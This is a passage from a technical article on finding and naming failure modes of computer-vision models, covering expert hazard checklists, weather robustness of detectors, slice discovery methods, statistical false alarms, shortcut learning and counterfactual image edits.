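The list also covers the man between the vans, since Zendel and colleagues illustrate the guide word "part of" with one object partly hiding another.

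The work took a year, with at least three authors on each location. Some combinations were meaningless, since "close" and "remote" do not apply to a camera's electronics, but others had several meanings. The final list has 947 entries. Some are far-fetched, such as entry 55, which is a light source that moves so fast that relativistic effects appear. The list also has gaps marked "MISSING", and many entries only refer the reader to another. Several entries can result in the same dark image, including a lamp that is off, a lamp that emits the wrong part of the spectrum and a short exposure, so someone who has only the image may not be able to tell which entry applies.

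### Testing the checklist on stereo cameras

Zendel and colleagues tested the list on stereo vision, in which software estimates distance by comparing images from two side-by-side cameras. A nearby point shifts more between the two images than a distant one, and this shift is called disparity. Six experts reviewed the 947 entries. They judged 552 irrelevant to stereo vision and another 106 impossible to check from existing test images, which left 289.

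The experts then searched three widely used datasets for these 289 conditions and outlined the areas where they found them. Six algorithms calculated disparities for the same images. A pixel counted as wrong if its disparity was more than two pixels off or if the algorithm gave no value. The last column of the table shows the lowest and highest ratios, among the six algorithms, of the error rate in the outlined areas to the error rate over the whole image.

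| Dataset | Image pairs | Entries found | Share of the 289 | Pixels with ground truth, whole image | Pixels with ground truth, outlined areas | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury 2006 (indoor scenes) | 26 | 34 | 12% | 95.9% | 92.5% | 1.15 to 1.95 |
| Middlebury 2014 (indoor scenes) | 23 | 57 | 20% | 96.9% | 91.2% | 1.47 to 1.97 |
| KITTI (street scenes) | 194 | 76 | 26% | 45.7% | 37.4% | 1.05 to 2.23 |

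All eighteen ratios are above 1. As a control, Zendel and colleagues placed boxes of the same size at random positions. The error rates there were close to those for the whole image, so the small size of the outlined areas doesn't explain the higher error rates inside them. The experts had found places where the algorithms did worse than average, sometimes more than twice as badly.

The counts in the fourth column may be more useful to a car maker than the ratios. Even KITTI contained only about a quarter of the conditions that the experts considered relevant. Most of the entries found in the datasets involved too much light, too little light, bare surfaces or occlusion. Effects of the medium, the sensor and several light sources acting together were largely absent, so an algorithm could do very well on all three datasets without being tested on them.

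The ratios are rough. The experts had to mark each condition only once per dataset, so the remaining images included other examples of it, which raised the comparison average. This probably made the ratios too small. But an expert who needs only one example of glare may pick the most striking one, which would make the ratios too large.

KITTI's ground truth is also incomplete, which helps explain why both the lowest and the highest ratio come from that dataset. The laser scanner used to collect it provided values for less than half of the pixels. Reflections, transparent surfaces and very dark materials cause errors in both the scanner and the cameras, so the ground truth is often missing where an error is most likely.

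The experiment also provides little evidence about whether the list is complete. Zendel and colleagues hope that the list can ensure complete test sets, and they propose measuring this by the share of relevant entries that a dataset contains. But this measure can't detect conditions that the list omits. Finding what the experts overlooked would require studying the errors outside the outlined areas, which the comparison treats only as background. The ratios are also averages over many conditions, so they can't show that each entry belongs on the list.

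### Hard for people, hard for networks

The six algorithms were largely hand-designed, which made the experts' task easier. A classic stereo algorithm matches each small patch in the left image to the most similar patch in the right one. Anyone who knows this can predict that it will fail on a blank white wall, where all patches look alike. A neural network has no such published procedure, so an engineer may list conditions that the network handles well and miss others that make it fail.

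In 2019, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published ImageNet-C, a *corruption benchmark* made by taking a standard collection of photographs and adding noise, blur, artificial weather and digital damage, each at five levels of intensity. The dataset represents a list of input conditions that experts chose in advance, and for years it was the usual test of whether an image classifier could handle unfamiliar conditions.

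Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argue that ImageNet-C no longer tests how models handle unfamiliar distortions when those models were trained on huge collections of web images, because the collections are full of blurred, noisy and badly compressed pictures. Recent models' scores on ImageNet-C have also levelled off. Li and colleagues therefore designed six distortions too strange to be common online, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures. They tested 58 models on these distortions and had 19 people classify distorted images in a laboratory, and found that the best models matched or beat the best people.

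A list of difficult conditions can go out of date when training data changes, even if road conditions stay the same. The blur in ImageNet-C bothers human viewers as much as it did in 2019, but the training data has changed since then. The comparison with people is limited, however, because each image required a choice among only 16 classes, which is easier than finding every pedestrian in a street.

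Other researchers have compared human and machine difficulty directly. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, measured how much each of 65 distortion settings hurts human performance:

Δ = (mean score on distorted images − mean score on undistorted images) / standard deviation on undistorted images,

where the score is human accuracy after a logit transformation, which stretches the scale near 0 and 100%. As images became harder for people by this measure, they generally became harder for models too, although people often did better than models on heavily blurred images. The individual mistakes matched less well. People tended to get the same images wrong as other people, and no model agreed with them to the same extent.

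*Do Vision Models Develop Human-Like Progressive Difficulty Understanding?* (2025) tested models on generated images of objects at three levels of difficulty for attributes such as occlusion. In a human-like pattern, a model that fails on an easy image also fails on a harder one. Most current models followed this pattern about 80 to 90% of the time.

These results weaken the objection to FMEA. Each FMEA row covers a condition rather than an individual image, and experts who expect more blur or occlusion to cause more errors will usually be right. But both studies mainly compare milder and stronger versions of the same difficulty. They give less support to ranking different conditions, such as fog and darkness, and none to the assumption that experts will think of every condition that matters.

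*Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example of what experts' lists might miss. It used 51 human labels per image to find images that people agreed on, then looked for those that were difficult for an image classifier. Some were simple for people and well represented in the training data, yet the network's prediction settled only in its later layers. Cluttered backgrounds, such as those containing people or text, were one source of difficulty. The network was an older design working on tiny images, so the study shows that such cases exist but not how common they are in a modern detector.

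### Detectors in fog and after dark

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, tested four of the conditions any expert would list. They trained five detectors only on clear daytime scenes, then ran them on images of fog, rain, snow or darkness from a second dataset. The table shows how much of their clear-day mAP the detectors lost, from the least to the most affected detector. An improvement counts as a loss of zero.

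| Condition | Loss over cars, buses, trucks and people | Loss for people only |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0 to 3% | 9 to 13% |
| Rain | 19 to 35% | 21 to 27% |
| Snow | 16 to 24% | 1 to 11% |
| Night | 50 to 63% | 35 to 49% |

The experts' list partly passes this test. Night is by far the worst condition in both columns, as expected for detectors trained without night images. The fog result is more surprising, since many drivers would put fog near the top of the list, but the average over all classes suggests that a car maker could almost leave it out.

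That would be a mistake for a pedestrian detector. YOLO11m, the most accurate of the five on clear days, did worse on people in fog but better on buses. Its score fell from 0.64 to 0.57 for people and rose from 0.62 to 0.69 for buses. The fog images contain only 23 buses, but mAP gives each class equal weight, so those buses counted as much as the 238 people. A team deciding whether to give a condition a row therefore needs results for the objects it cares about, and enough examples of those objects.

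Darkness mainly caused one kind of output error, missed detections. YOLO11m found 55% of the labelled people in clear daylight but only 36% at night. The share of its "person" boxes that were correct hardly changed, at 75% in daylight and 74% at night.

Mahin and colleagues go too far in attributing the losses to the conditions alone. Their clear images come from one dataset and their difficult ones from another, so differences in places, cameras and labelling may account for part of the loss. The results also do not show that these detectors cannot work in the dark, because training on night scenes might have recovered much of the loss.

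In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) studied a detector's confidence threshold, the score a box needs before the detector reports it. They allowed the detector to miss 20% of objects on average. With a threshold chosen on clear days, it missed 28 to 36% at night. A lower threshold for night brought the misses back within the limit but produced 43 to 117 false detections per image, far too many for a car that might brake for any of them.

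In another dataset, Taylor and colleagues used one threshold for fog, rain, snow and sandstorms, and fog was the condition that exceeded it, with 25% of objects missed. Mahin and colleagues found only tiny losses in fog, but the results may not conflict, because the two teams used different detectors, datasets and measures, and "fog" can mean a light haze or near-zero visibility. Khastgir's taxonomy recommends measuring visibility in metres. A row with that figure would at least let a team check whether two tests concern the same condition.

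Better definitions would still have left some relevant conditions off the list. The detector in the example relies partly on crossing stripes, and the man between the vans was well away from any crossing. Khastgir includes pedestrian crossings among the structures a road may have, so a careful team might test the detector on streets with and without them. But an expert listing difficult conditions has little reason to include "no crossing in view", because a person looks the same to her with or without stripes on the road. She is more likely to find that condition by collecting the detector's misses and looking for what they have in common.

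## Naming failures by input conditions found in the model's errors

A radiologist found an input condition linked to failure by reviewing the errors of a network that detects disease in chest X-rays. The network had missed many cases of pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, and most of these had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat it. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) reports a separate AUC for cases with and without a drain. The AUC is the probability that the network gives a higher score to a random X-ray with the disease than to a random one without it. It was 0.87 for all cases, 0.94 for those with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The overall AUC mostly reflected the cases with a drain, which made up 80% of the total. Those patients were already being treated,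 whereas an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this *hidden stratification*. The data contain unlabelled subsets, and a good average can hide a poor result on one of them. A specialist can label subsets beforehand. Such labels revealed that a network for hip fractures detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. Like the experts' checklists, these labels cover only what the specialist has thought of. Someone reading through the errors can also miss a pattern, especially a rare one.

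The researchers therefore tried a simple clustering algorithm that grouped the images by the network's internal activity. Among the pneumothorax cases, 17% of patients in the high-error cluster had a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. On limb X-rays, the clusters hardly differed in the properties that mattered.

### When a subset counts as a slice

A *slice* is a subset of inputs that share a property and on which engineers measure performance separately. A slice S is a candidate for a row in the FMEA table if

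error(S) − error(all inputs) > margin, and S has at least a minimum number of members,

where error(S) is the share of wrong outputs in S. The margin depends on the application. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, use 10 percentage points in their experiments, but they compare S with the remaining inputs instead of with all of them. This makes a difference for large slices. If S contains a share p of the data, then

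error(S) − error(all inputs) = (1 − p) × (error(S) − error(remaining inputs)).

A slice with half of the data must therefore be 20 points worse than the rest to be 10 points worse than the average.

The members must also share a property that engineers can recognise without knowing whether the model was right. Otherwise the set of all missed pedestrians would qualify, since it meets the first two conditions with an error rate of 100%. Eyuboglu and colleagues call a slice *coherent* if it matches a concept that an expert in the field would know, such as "X-rays without a chest drain".

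### How Domino finds and names a slice

Domino is a slice discovery method, a program that searches a labelled test set for coherent slices with many errors. It has three steps.

1. **Embed.** CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, turns each image into an *embedding*, a list of numbers z. It does the same for phrases, and images and phrases with similar meanings get similar numbers.
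2. **Slice.** Domino fits a *mixture model*, which assumes that every image belongs to one of several groups. Each group has its own typical embedding, its own mix of correct labels y and its own mix of predictions ŷ. The program adjusts the groups to maximise

   Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(group j) · P(zᵢ | j) · P(yᵢ | j)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | j)^γ.

The embedding term groups images with similar content, and the last two terms group images with the same kind of error. γ sets the balance between them. Domino keeps the groups in which labels and predictions differ most.
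3. **Describe.** Domino averages the embeddings in a group, subtracts the average for the group's most common class, and finds the best match in a prepared list of phrases. The subtraction removes what all pedestrians have in common, so the result is "night" rather than "person".

To use Domino on the pedestrian detector, an engineer could crop the image around each labelled person and record whether the detector found them. Domino might then return a group of dark, half-hidden figures. It could not find the condition "no crossing in view" if the crops were too tight to show the street.

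Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 combinations of a dataset, a model and a known weak slice. They created the slices by making a type of image rare, correlating a second property with the label, or adding wrong labels. Domino found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For everyday photographs, the first phrase it gave to describe a slice was the slice's name or a synonym in 35 to 41% of cases, depending on how the slice had been created. The researchers warn that such a tool could give users a false sense of security, which is a reasonable concern given that Domino missed nearly two thirds of the slices.

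The results for the second kind of slice are the most relevant to the pedestrian detector, because crossing stripes were correlated with the label in its training data. On these slices, Domino's mixture model did worse than a crude method that only sorted images by their label and prediction. Presumably most errors in such a case have the same cause, so an engineer can see the pattern by looking at all the misses together.

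In everyday photographs, embeddings from the tested model's own internal activity were generally worse than CLIP embeddings for finding slices, but they were almost as good when the model relied on a second property. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) explains that training teaches networks to ignore irrelevant variation, so clusters of their internal activity may not reveal failures caused by how a machine took the image.

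### Clustering the failures for a safety analysis

In *Fibres of Failure*, Carlsson, Carlsson and Vejdemo-Johansson (2018) grouped errors specifically to list failure modes. They trained a network to read handwritten digits, then flipped a quarter of the pixels at random, which cut its accuracy from 99% to 40%. They sorted the images into overlapping bands by how wrong the prediction was, clustered the images within each band and linked clusters that shared images. A group of at least 15 images counted as a failure mode if the network's accuracy on it was below the 99% it reached on clean digits.

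This produced about 41 failure modes, although there was only one input condition, the noise. The groups differed in the true digit and in how the network misread it. In three of them, for example, the network mostly misread fives as eights, but its next guesses differed between groups. A second program learned to recognise members of each group without anyone having to specify what they had in common. It replaced the network's answer with the group's true digit, which raised accuracy on new noisy images from 41% to 60%.

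Car safety standards require engineers to identify unsafe conditions. *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2020) presents HUDD, a tool to help them do this. The test cases included networks that monitor a driver's eyes and head. For each failing image, HUDD calculates how much every neuron contributed to the output, then groups images with similar patterns of contributions. It formed between 14 and 71 clusters per network. An engineer who looked at five images from each cluster would see only 1.5 to 23% of the failing images.

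One of the clusters contained images of eyes looking straight ahead. The network classified gaze into eight directions, none of which was "straight ahead", so it got every one of these images wrong. A checklist of conditions such as rain or darkness would not reveal this cause.

Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2022), in *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction*, replaced HUDD with SAFE, which uses a general-purpose image network and so doesn't need access to the network being tested. Both teams checked their clusters against the settings of the simulator that generated the images. A cluster passed if its images had similar values for a setting and their average was near a value the researchers considered unsafe. HUDD's pass rates ranged from 57 to 88% across three networks, and SAFE's from 86 to 100%.

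The test is lenient. For gaze angle, the unsafe values are the eight boundaries between gaze directions, which are 45 degrees apart, and "near" means within a quarter of that distance. Half of all angles are that close to a boundary, so a cluster around a random angle would have an even chance of passing.

A more basic weakness of HUDD and SAFE is that they cluster only the failing images. If 70% of the missed pedestrians have a parked car nearby, an engineer can't tell whether parked cars are linked to the failures without knowing how many of the detected pedestrians have one nearby too. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022), in *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events*, address this with a tool called SEDE. It uses a simulator to generate more images like those in a cluster, including some that the network gets right, and then looks for settings that separate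 the failures from the successes. It expresses these as a rule, such as "head turned by more than 60 degrees and light from an angle above 45 degrees". Accuracy dropped by up to 80% in the regions that these rules described. A test team can use such a rule directly if the simulator has a setting for the relevant property.

### Asking people where the model fails

Most tools rely on a person to describe what the inputs in a cluster have in common. Attaoui and colleagues showed 19 doctoral students images from a cluster and asked them to choose a description from a list. The students chose correctly in 89% of cases with five images and in 74% with fifteen, although with so few participants the decline may be due to chance.

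In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) gave 15 computer science students the harder task of describing in their own words where a network failed. They trained the network to recognise objects in everyday photographs and showed the students groups of 20 images, many of which it had got wrong. For each description, the researchers collected up to 40 matching images and counted the description as correct if the network's accuracy on them was at least 20 percentage points lower than for the object in general.

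| Source of the images | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduced PlaneSpot, a slice discovery method. Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. Even with Domino, about a quarter of the descriptions would have led engineers to collect data for a problem that did not exist or was smaller than they thought.

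Descriptions that fitted the images well were no more likely to be correct. Those that matched at least 15 of the 20 images were right 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions based on the two methods. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this is because the methods look for errors. A method can fill a group with the few photographs of broccoli on pizza that the network got wrong and leave out the many that it got right. A student who sees pizza in every image will then wrongly conclude that pizza causes the errors.

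The percentages are approximate, because Johnson and colleagues used CLIP to find matching images, and CLIP ranks clear, typical views higher. The network recognised broccoli in 88% of the 100 photographs that CLIP ranked highest but in only 58% of all broccoli photographs. To compensate, they also used CLIP to select the comparison images, and their main findings held when they varied the procedure.

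### Slices that start as sentences

*FailureAtlas* (2025) describes a shift from clustering to "tag-then-slice" methods, in which a person or a model tags the images and a program searches for combinations of tags with many errors. One such method, HiBug2, might tag a pedestrian as "night" and "occluded". *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that tags lose relationships between objects, such as a bicycle partly hidden by a person or a dumpster that looks like a truck.

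GH-ESD describes possible failure conditions in whole sentences. A language model suggests some from a description of the task, and others come from captions of the images. A vision-language model then scores how well each object fits each sentence, from 0 to 1, and the method keeps a sentence if the error rate rises with this score. In one test, it confirmed the sentence about dumpsters but rejected "very distant cars" because the errors showed no consistent trend. It could not reach a decision on cars severely hidden by trees because there were too few of them.

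Zhang and colleagues compared the methods by *precision at 10*, the share of a slice's ten highest-ranked images that actually belong to the slice. Waterbirds and NICO++ are image-classification datasets in which backgrounds correlate with the labels. GESD, the team's own benchmark for object detectors, took annotators 1,500 hours.

| Method | Basis of the slices | Waterbirds | NICO++ | GESD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
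| Domino | Clusters | 1.00 | 0.24 to 0.27 | Not tested |
| FACTS | Clusters | 1.00 | 0.56 to 0.62 | 0.28 (adapted) |
| LADDER | Attributes in words | 0.86 | 0.32 to 0.54 | Not tested |
| HiBug2 | Combinations of tags | Not tested | Not tested | 0.63 |
| GH-ESD | Sentences | 1.00 | 0.64 to 0.69 | 0.73 |

Domino's perfect score on Waterbirds is little evidence of how well it handles harder problems, on which GH-ESD does better. On GESD, GH-ESD scores higher for missed objects (0.79) than for false detections (0.64), which suits a pedestrian detector. But the benchmark inflates every method's score. Three experts defined its slices, and the team then replaced every prediction outside those slices with the correct answer, whereas a real detector also makes errors that belong to no known slice.

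GH-ESD scored 0.62 with only the sentences that the language model suggested from the task description, and 0.21 with only those from the captions. So most of its success comes from a list of likely difficulties, much like the experts' checklists, that a model wrote without looking at the images. The method uses the detector's errors mainly to test that list. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the list may be incomplete and that statistics can't reveal a failure that is too rare in the test data.

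*Beyond Metadata* (2026), part of the search for unlabelled subsets in medicine, points out that the failures that matter to doctors don't always match the information developers have about each image. Slicing the data by age, sex or hospital can therefore miss these failures.

### Bad slices by chance

Every method that searches many subsets will find some with high error rates, even if the model has no particular weakness. Suppose the pedestrian detector misses 20% of people under all conditions. Engineers divide its test results into slices of 50 people and flag any slice with more than 30% misses. The probability of flagging a given slice is

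P(16 or more misses) = Σ C(50, m) · 0.2ᵐ · 0.8⁵⁰⁻ᵐ, summed over m = 16 to 50,

or about 3%. That is tolerable for ten slices. But HiBug2 produced 3,666 combinations of tags on GESD, and the same number of slices of 50 people would lead to about 113 false alarms. The slices would overlap, but this doesn't change the expected number.

A high miss rate is much less likely to arise by chance in a larger slice. With 500 people, the probability of more than 30% misses falls below one in a million. *FreaAI* (2021) makes the same point about tabular data, where a given shortfall in performance is stronger evidence in a larger slice. But dangerous conditions are often rare. The hip-fracture data contained only 38 subtle fractures, so one more miss would have lowered their detection rate by more than two percentage points.

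Engineers can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence as the number of slices grows. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 3,666 slices, a slice of 50 people would then need at least 24 misses, or 48%, to be flagged. Engineers would avoid nearly all false alarms but overlook most slices with a true miss rate of 35%. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) compares this correction with two less strict procedures, which limit the share of false alarms among the flagged slices instead of trying to avoid every one.

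A better remedy is to test the candidates on data not used in the search. *SubROC* (2025) splits a dataset in two, searches one part for weak subgroups and tests them on the other. It compares each subgroup with 1,000 random subsets of the same size and class balance, and still corrects for the number of subgroups tested. If the engineers tested each of their 113 false alarms on 50 new people, only three or four would exceed 30% again.

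Engineers also need fresh data when the model really is weak on a slice. They noticed the slice partly because the model did badly on it in the first test, so that result probably overstates the error rate. They should base the occurrence score on the second test. Neighbouring frames from the same drive don't count as fresh data because they aren't independent.

Published methods don't always follow this rule. Johnson and colleagues took their matching images from the same dataset that the algorithms had searched, so their success rates may be somewhat too high. GH-ESD measures the trend between score and error in many short stretches of the data and keeps the steepest, which favours lucky results. Zhang and colleagues also tried a rank correlation with a correction for multiple tests. It performed about as well (0.78 versus 0.77 on a combined measure of precision and recall) and would be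 the better choice for a safety case.

Finding enough new examples of a rare condition takes work. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) reduces that work for text by having a program choose which errors to show a person, who says whether each one belongs to the slice. The program then uses those answers to choose the next errors.

### Clusters without a usable name

A cluster of errors can pass every statistical test and still be unusable as a failure mode if engineers can't tell what condition its inputs share. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023) describes a process in which engineers treat each cluster as a scenario where the network is likely to fail, then judge how likely the scenario is, how dangerous it would be and what could be done about it. They can't estimate how often a scenario will occur on the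 road if they know it only as "cluster 17".

Sometimes the images have nothing in common that a person can see. The HUDD team calls these groups "spurious clusters". In other cases the shared property is visible, but the tools have no way to specify it. Some of HUDD's clusters contained narrow, almond-shaped eyes or bright teeth that stood out in grey images. The researchers recognised both, but the simulator had no setting for either, so they couldn't simply generate more images of that kind.

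People may also disagree on what to name a failure. Johnson and colleagues compared the descriptions three students gave for the same group of images. All three descriptions were equivalent for only 25% of the groups, and all three differed for 30%. Some descriptions are also too vague to test. For example, two engineers can't apply "far away from the camera" consistently unless it specifies a distance.

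A cluster without a name is also hard to follow from one version of a model to the next. Attaoui and colleagues trained the gaze network ten times on different splits of the data, and SAFE found between 14 and 31 clusters. An engineer could check whether a retrained network still has trouble with "head turned far to the left", but could not reliably find the old cluster 17 among the new ones. This matters less for retraining or automatic correction, as in the experiment with noisy digits, because a program can use the images directly.

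Even a clearly named condition may not be the one that causes the errors. Suppose a search finds that the pedestrian detector misses people more often away from crossings, and fresh data confirm it. People away from crossings also step out from between parked vans more often, so the extra misses might be due to the vans, the missing stripes or both. The team can still enter the condition in its table and plan tests for it. But to find out which property causes the misses, it would have to change one and keep the other the same, for example by editing the stripes out of images of people in full view.

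## Naming failures by what the model has learned to rely on

The row "Treats crossing stripes as evidence of a pedestrian" describes the detector itself, so it claims more than "Performs poorly away from crossings". A reliable count of errors is enough to support the second row, but the first needs evidence that the stripes cause the difference in performance.

### Rules that pass the ordinary test

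The best-studied internal causes are *shortcuts*. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines these as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under harder conditions, such as everyday use.

The definition depends on how developers test. They usually divide their data at random into a training set and a test set, so any peculiarity of one is present in the other as well. Statisticians call such a test set i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed". An *out-of-distribution* test set differs from the training data in some systematic way. With these two kinds of test, Geirhos and colleagues arrange all possible decision rules in a nested series:

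all rules ⊃ rules that fit the training data ⊃ rules that pass the i.i.d. test ⊃ the intended rule.

A model has overfitted when it has learned a rule that fits the training data but fails on i.i.d. test data. A shortcut is a learned rule that also works on i.i.d. test data but fails on out-of-distribution data, where the intended rule still works.

Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement (the i.i.d. test). When stars and moons could appear anywhere, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned their positions instead of their shapes. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the i.i.d. test, since the moons were smaller, so no score on that test could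 have shown whether the network was using position, shape or pixel count.

A *spurious feature* is a property that correlates with the label in the training data but not reliably once the model is deployed, such as the position of a star or the stripes under a pedestrian. Geirhos and colleagues call such a property a shortcut *opportunity*, because it is only a shortcut if a trained model relies on it. An engineer who counts the training images and finds that most pedestrians stand on crossings has found an opportunity, but she still doesn't know whether the detector uses it. Some networks can't use a given opportunity. For example, a convolutional network, which applies the same filters all over the image, could not have learned to sort stars and moons by position.

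Whether a rule counts as a shortcut also depends on what people intended. A detector may reasonably treat a crossing's stripes as extra evidence of a pedestrian, because pedestrians are more common on crossings and people use context too. Geirhos and colleagues note that people react faster to objects in their expected surroundings, but that missing context harms their judgements much less than a network's. The row describes a failure because this detector can't recognise some people without the stripes.

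A shortcut can be hard to notice even in a system that seems to work. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and used how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions.

### Birds on the wrong background

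Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds in which they controlled the spurious feature, the background. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds from another collection. A network had to sort the birds into waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, and landbirds. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds appear in front of an ocean or lake and 95% of the landbirds in front of a forest. The two bird types and two kinds of background give four groups. The total of 4,795 images and the 56 in the smallest group are exact, and the other counts are estimates calculated from the percentages.

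| Group | Training images | Class that the background suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | about 3,500 | Right |
| Landbird on water | about 180 | Wrong |
| Waterbird on water | about 1,060 | Right |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | Wrong |

*Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy in whichever group the model does worst:

worst-group accuracy = minimum over groups g of (correct images in g / all images in g).

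A rule that used only the background would be right 95% of the time on data with these proportions, but its worst-group accuracy would be zero. Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, in the usual way. Its average accuracy on test images was 97.3% and its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%, so it must have used the birds to some extent. The average is high despite this weakness because each group is weighted by its share of the training data. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of that data, so a network that got all of them wrong would lose only 1.2 points of average accuracy.

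Nobody would have noticed the failure from the training results either, because the network classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. Presumably it had memorised those few images without learning anything that helped it classify new ones.

Sagawa and colleagues found similar gaps in data they had not assembled from cut-outs. A network that judged whether celebrities had blond hair averaged 94.8% accuracy but scored 41.1% on its worst group. Blond men made up less than 1% of its training images. A language model that judged whether one sentence contradicts another averaged 82.5% and scored 65.7% on its worst group. In its training data, words such as "never" and "nothing" are much more common in contradictory sentences.

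These gaps are weaker evidence of a cause than the gap in Waterbirds. Because the researchers pasted in the backgrounds, a waterbird on land should differ from a waterbird on water only in its background, provided they didn't match birds to backgrounds systematically. Blond men may differ from other people in the photographs in age, lighting or hair length as well as in sex. A low score for such a group therefore identifies an input condition under which the network does badly, but not what the network relies on.

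Each of the four groups can also hide differences among its members. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the minority group of Waterbirds and reported that the worst-group accuracy of one leading training method then dropped by about 34.7%. So a network can do well on waterbirds on land overall but badly on some of the species in that group.

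### The same training, a different rule

In the example with stars and moons, three rules fitted the data equally well. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on the ordinary test but behave differently elsewhere.

Researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on the same photographs with the same settings, except for the random seed, the number that determines chance elements of training such as the initial weights. On the ordinary test, the copies averaged about 76% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On pixelated photographs from the corruption benchmark ImageNet-C, they averaged about 20%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A developer who looked only at the ordinary test would have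 had no reason to prefer one copy to another.

Changing the training settings can make a much larger difference. Sagawa and colleagues also trained the Waterbirds network with a strong penalty on large weights, and for only one pass through the data.

| Training of the Waterbirds network | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 21.3% |
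| One pass through the data | 93.8% | 6.7% |

The three networks had the same architecture and training images. The averages lie within 3.5 points of one another, but the last network behaves almost like the rule that uses only the background.

A row about an internal cause therefore describes only one trained model. When the car maker retrains its detector, the new version may rely less on stripes, rely more on them, or switch to something else, such as kerbs. This is a form of Salay and colleagues' objection that functions inside a network are accidents of the training run. The objection has limits here, because the spurious feature is still in the data. If most pedestrians in the training data stand on crossings, many retrained detectors will probably learn to use the stripes again.

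The team should record the model version in the row and repeat the test that justified the row after each retraining. It can reuse the test images even if it has to delete the row.

### Changing the cue and nothing else

The best evidence for an internal cause is an *intervention*. The engineer changes the suspected cue, keeps everything else in the image the same, and checks whether the error disappears. For the man between the vans, she could paint crossing stripes onto the road in front of him. If the detector now finds him, the absence of stripes contributed to the miss. Over many images, the effect of removing a cue is

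effect = P(miss | cue removed) − P(miss | cue present),

where both probabilities refer to the same people in the same scenes, so parked vans can't account for the difference.

Editing an image can cause errors of its own, for instance by leaving smudges that the detector has never seen. The engineer can allow for this by making an equally large edit that leaves the cue alone. Here is how the result might look for people on crossings, with invented figures:

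| People | Missed in the original images | Missed after she paints out the stripes | Missed after she repaints a patch of plain road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 fully visible by day | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| 100 half hidden at night | 30 | 64 | 33 |

Removing the stripes leads to 31 more misses than the control edit among the people who are hard to see, and only one more among the others. An engineer who tested only clear daylight scenes would have concluded that the detector did not need the stripes.

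Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, measure reliance by adding a cue instead of removing it. They start with images that lack the cue and that the model does not assign to class j, the class that the cue accompanied in training. Then

spurious score = P(model predicts j after they add the cue | it predicted another class before).

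A model counts as reliant if its score is above 0.85, and as normal if its score is below 0.1 for every cue and class tested. These limits suit models that researchers have deliberately made faulty. A detector that needs stripes only for people who are hard to see would probably score between the two limits.

Generative models can now make the edits. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) describes flipping a suspected cue in an image and measuring how much the classifier's confidence changes. The paper tests this measure on classifiers trained with different strengths of correlation between the cue and the label. If the measure works, the change in confidence should grow with the correlation. *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023) instead alters an image until the classifier's prediction changes, then uses the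 altered images to look for spurious correlations. This method detected them in existing classifiers of faces and waterbirds.

### Five detectors and a new background

In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) ran a large intervention test on object detectors. They took 1,079 images from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, each with a single labelled object. They replaced each background with a natural scene that contained no other detectable object, without changing how the labelled object looked.

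| Detector | Change in missed objects | Change in false detections | Change in all reported boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | +90% | −61% | −44% |
| D-FINE | +152% | −33% | −31% |
| YOLO26M | +159% | −48% | −36% |
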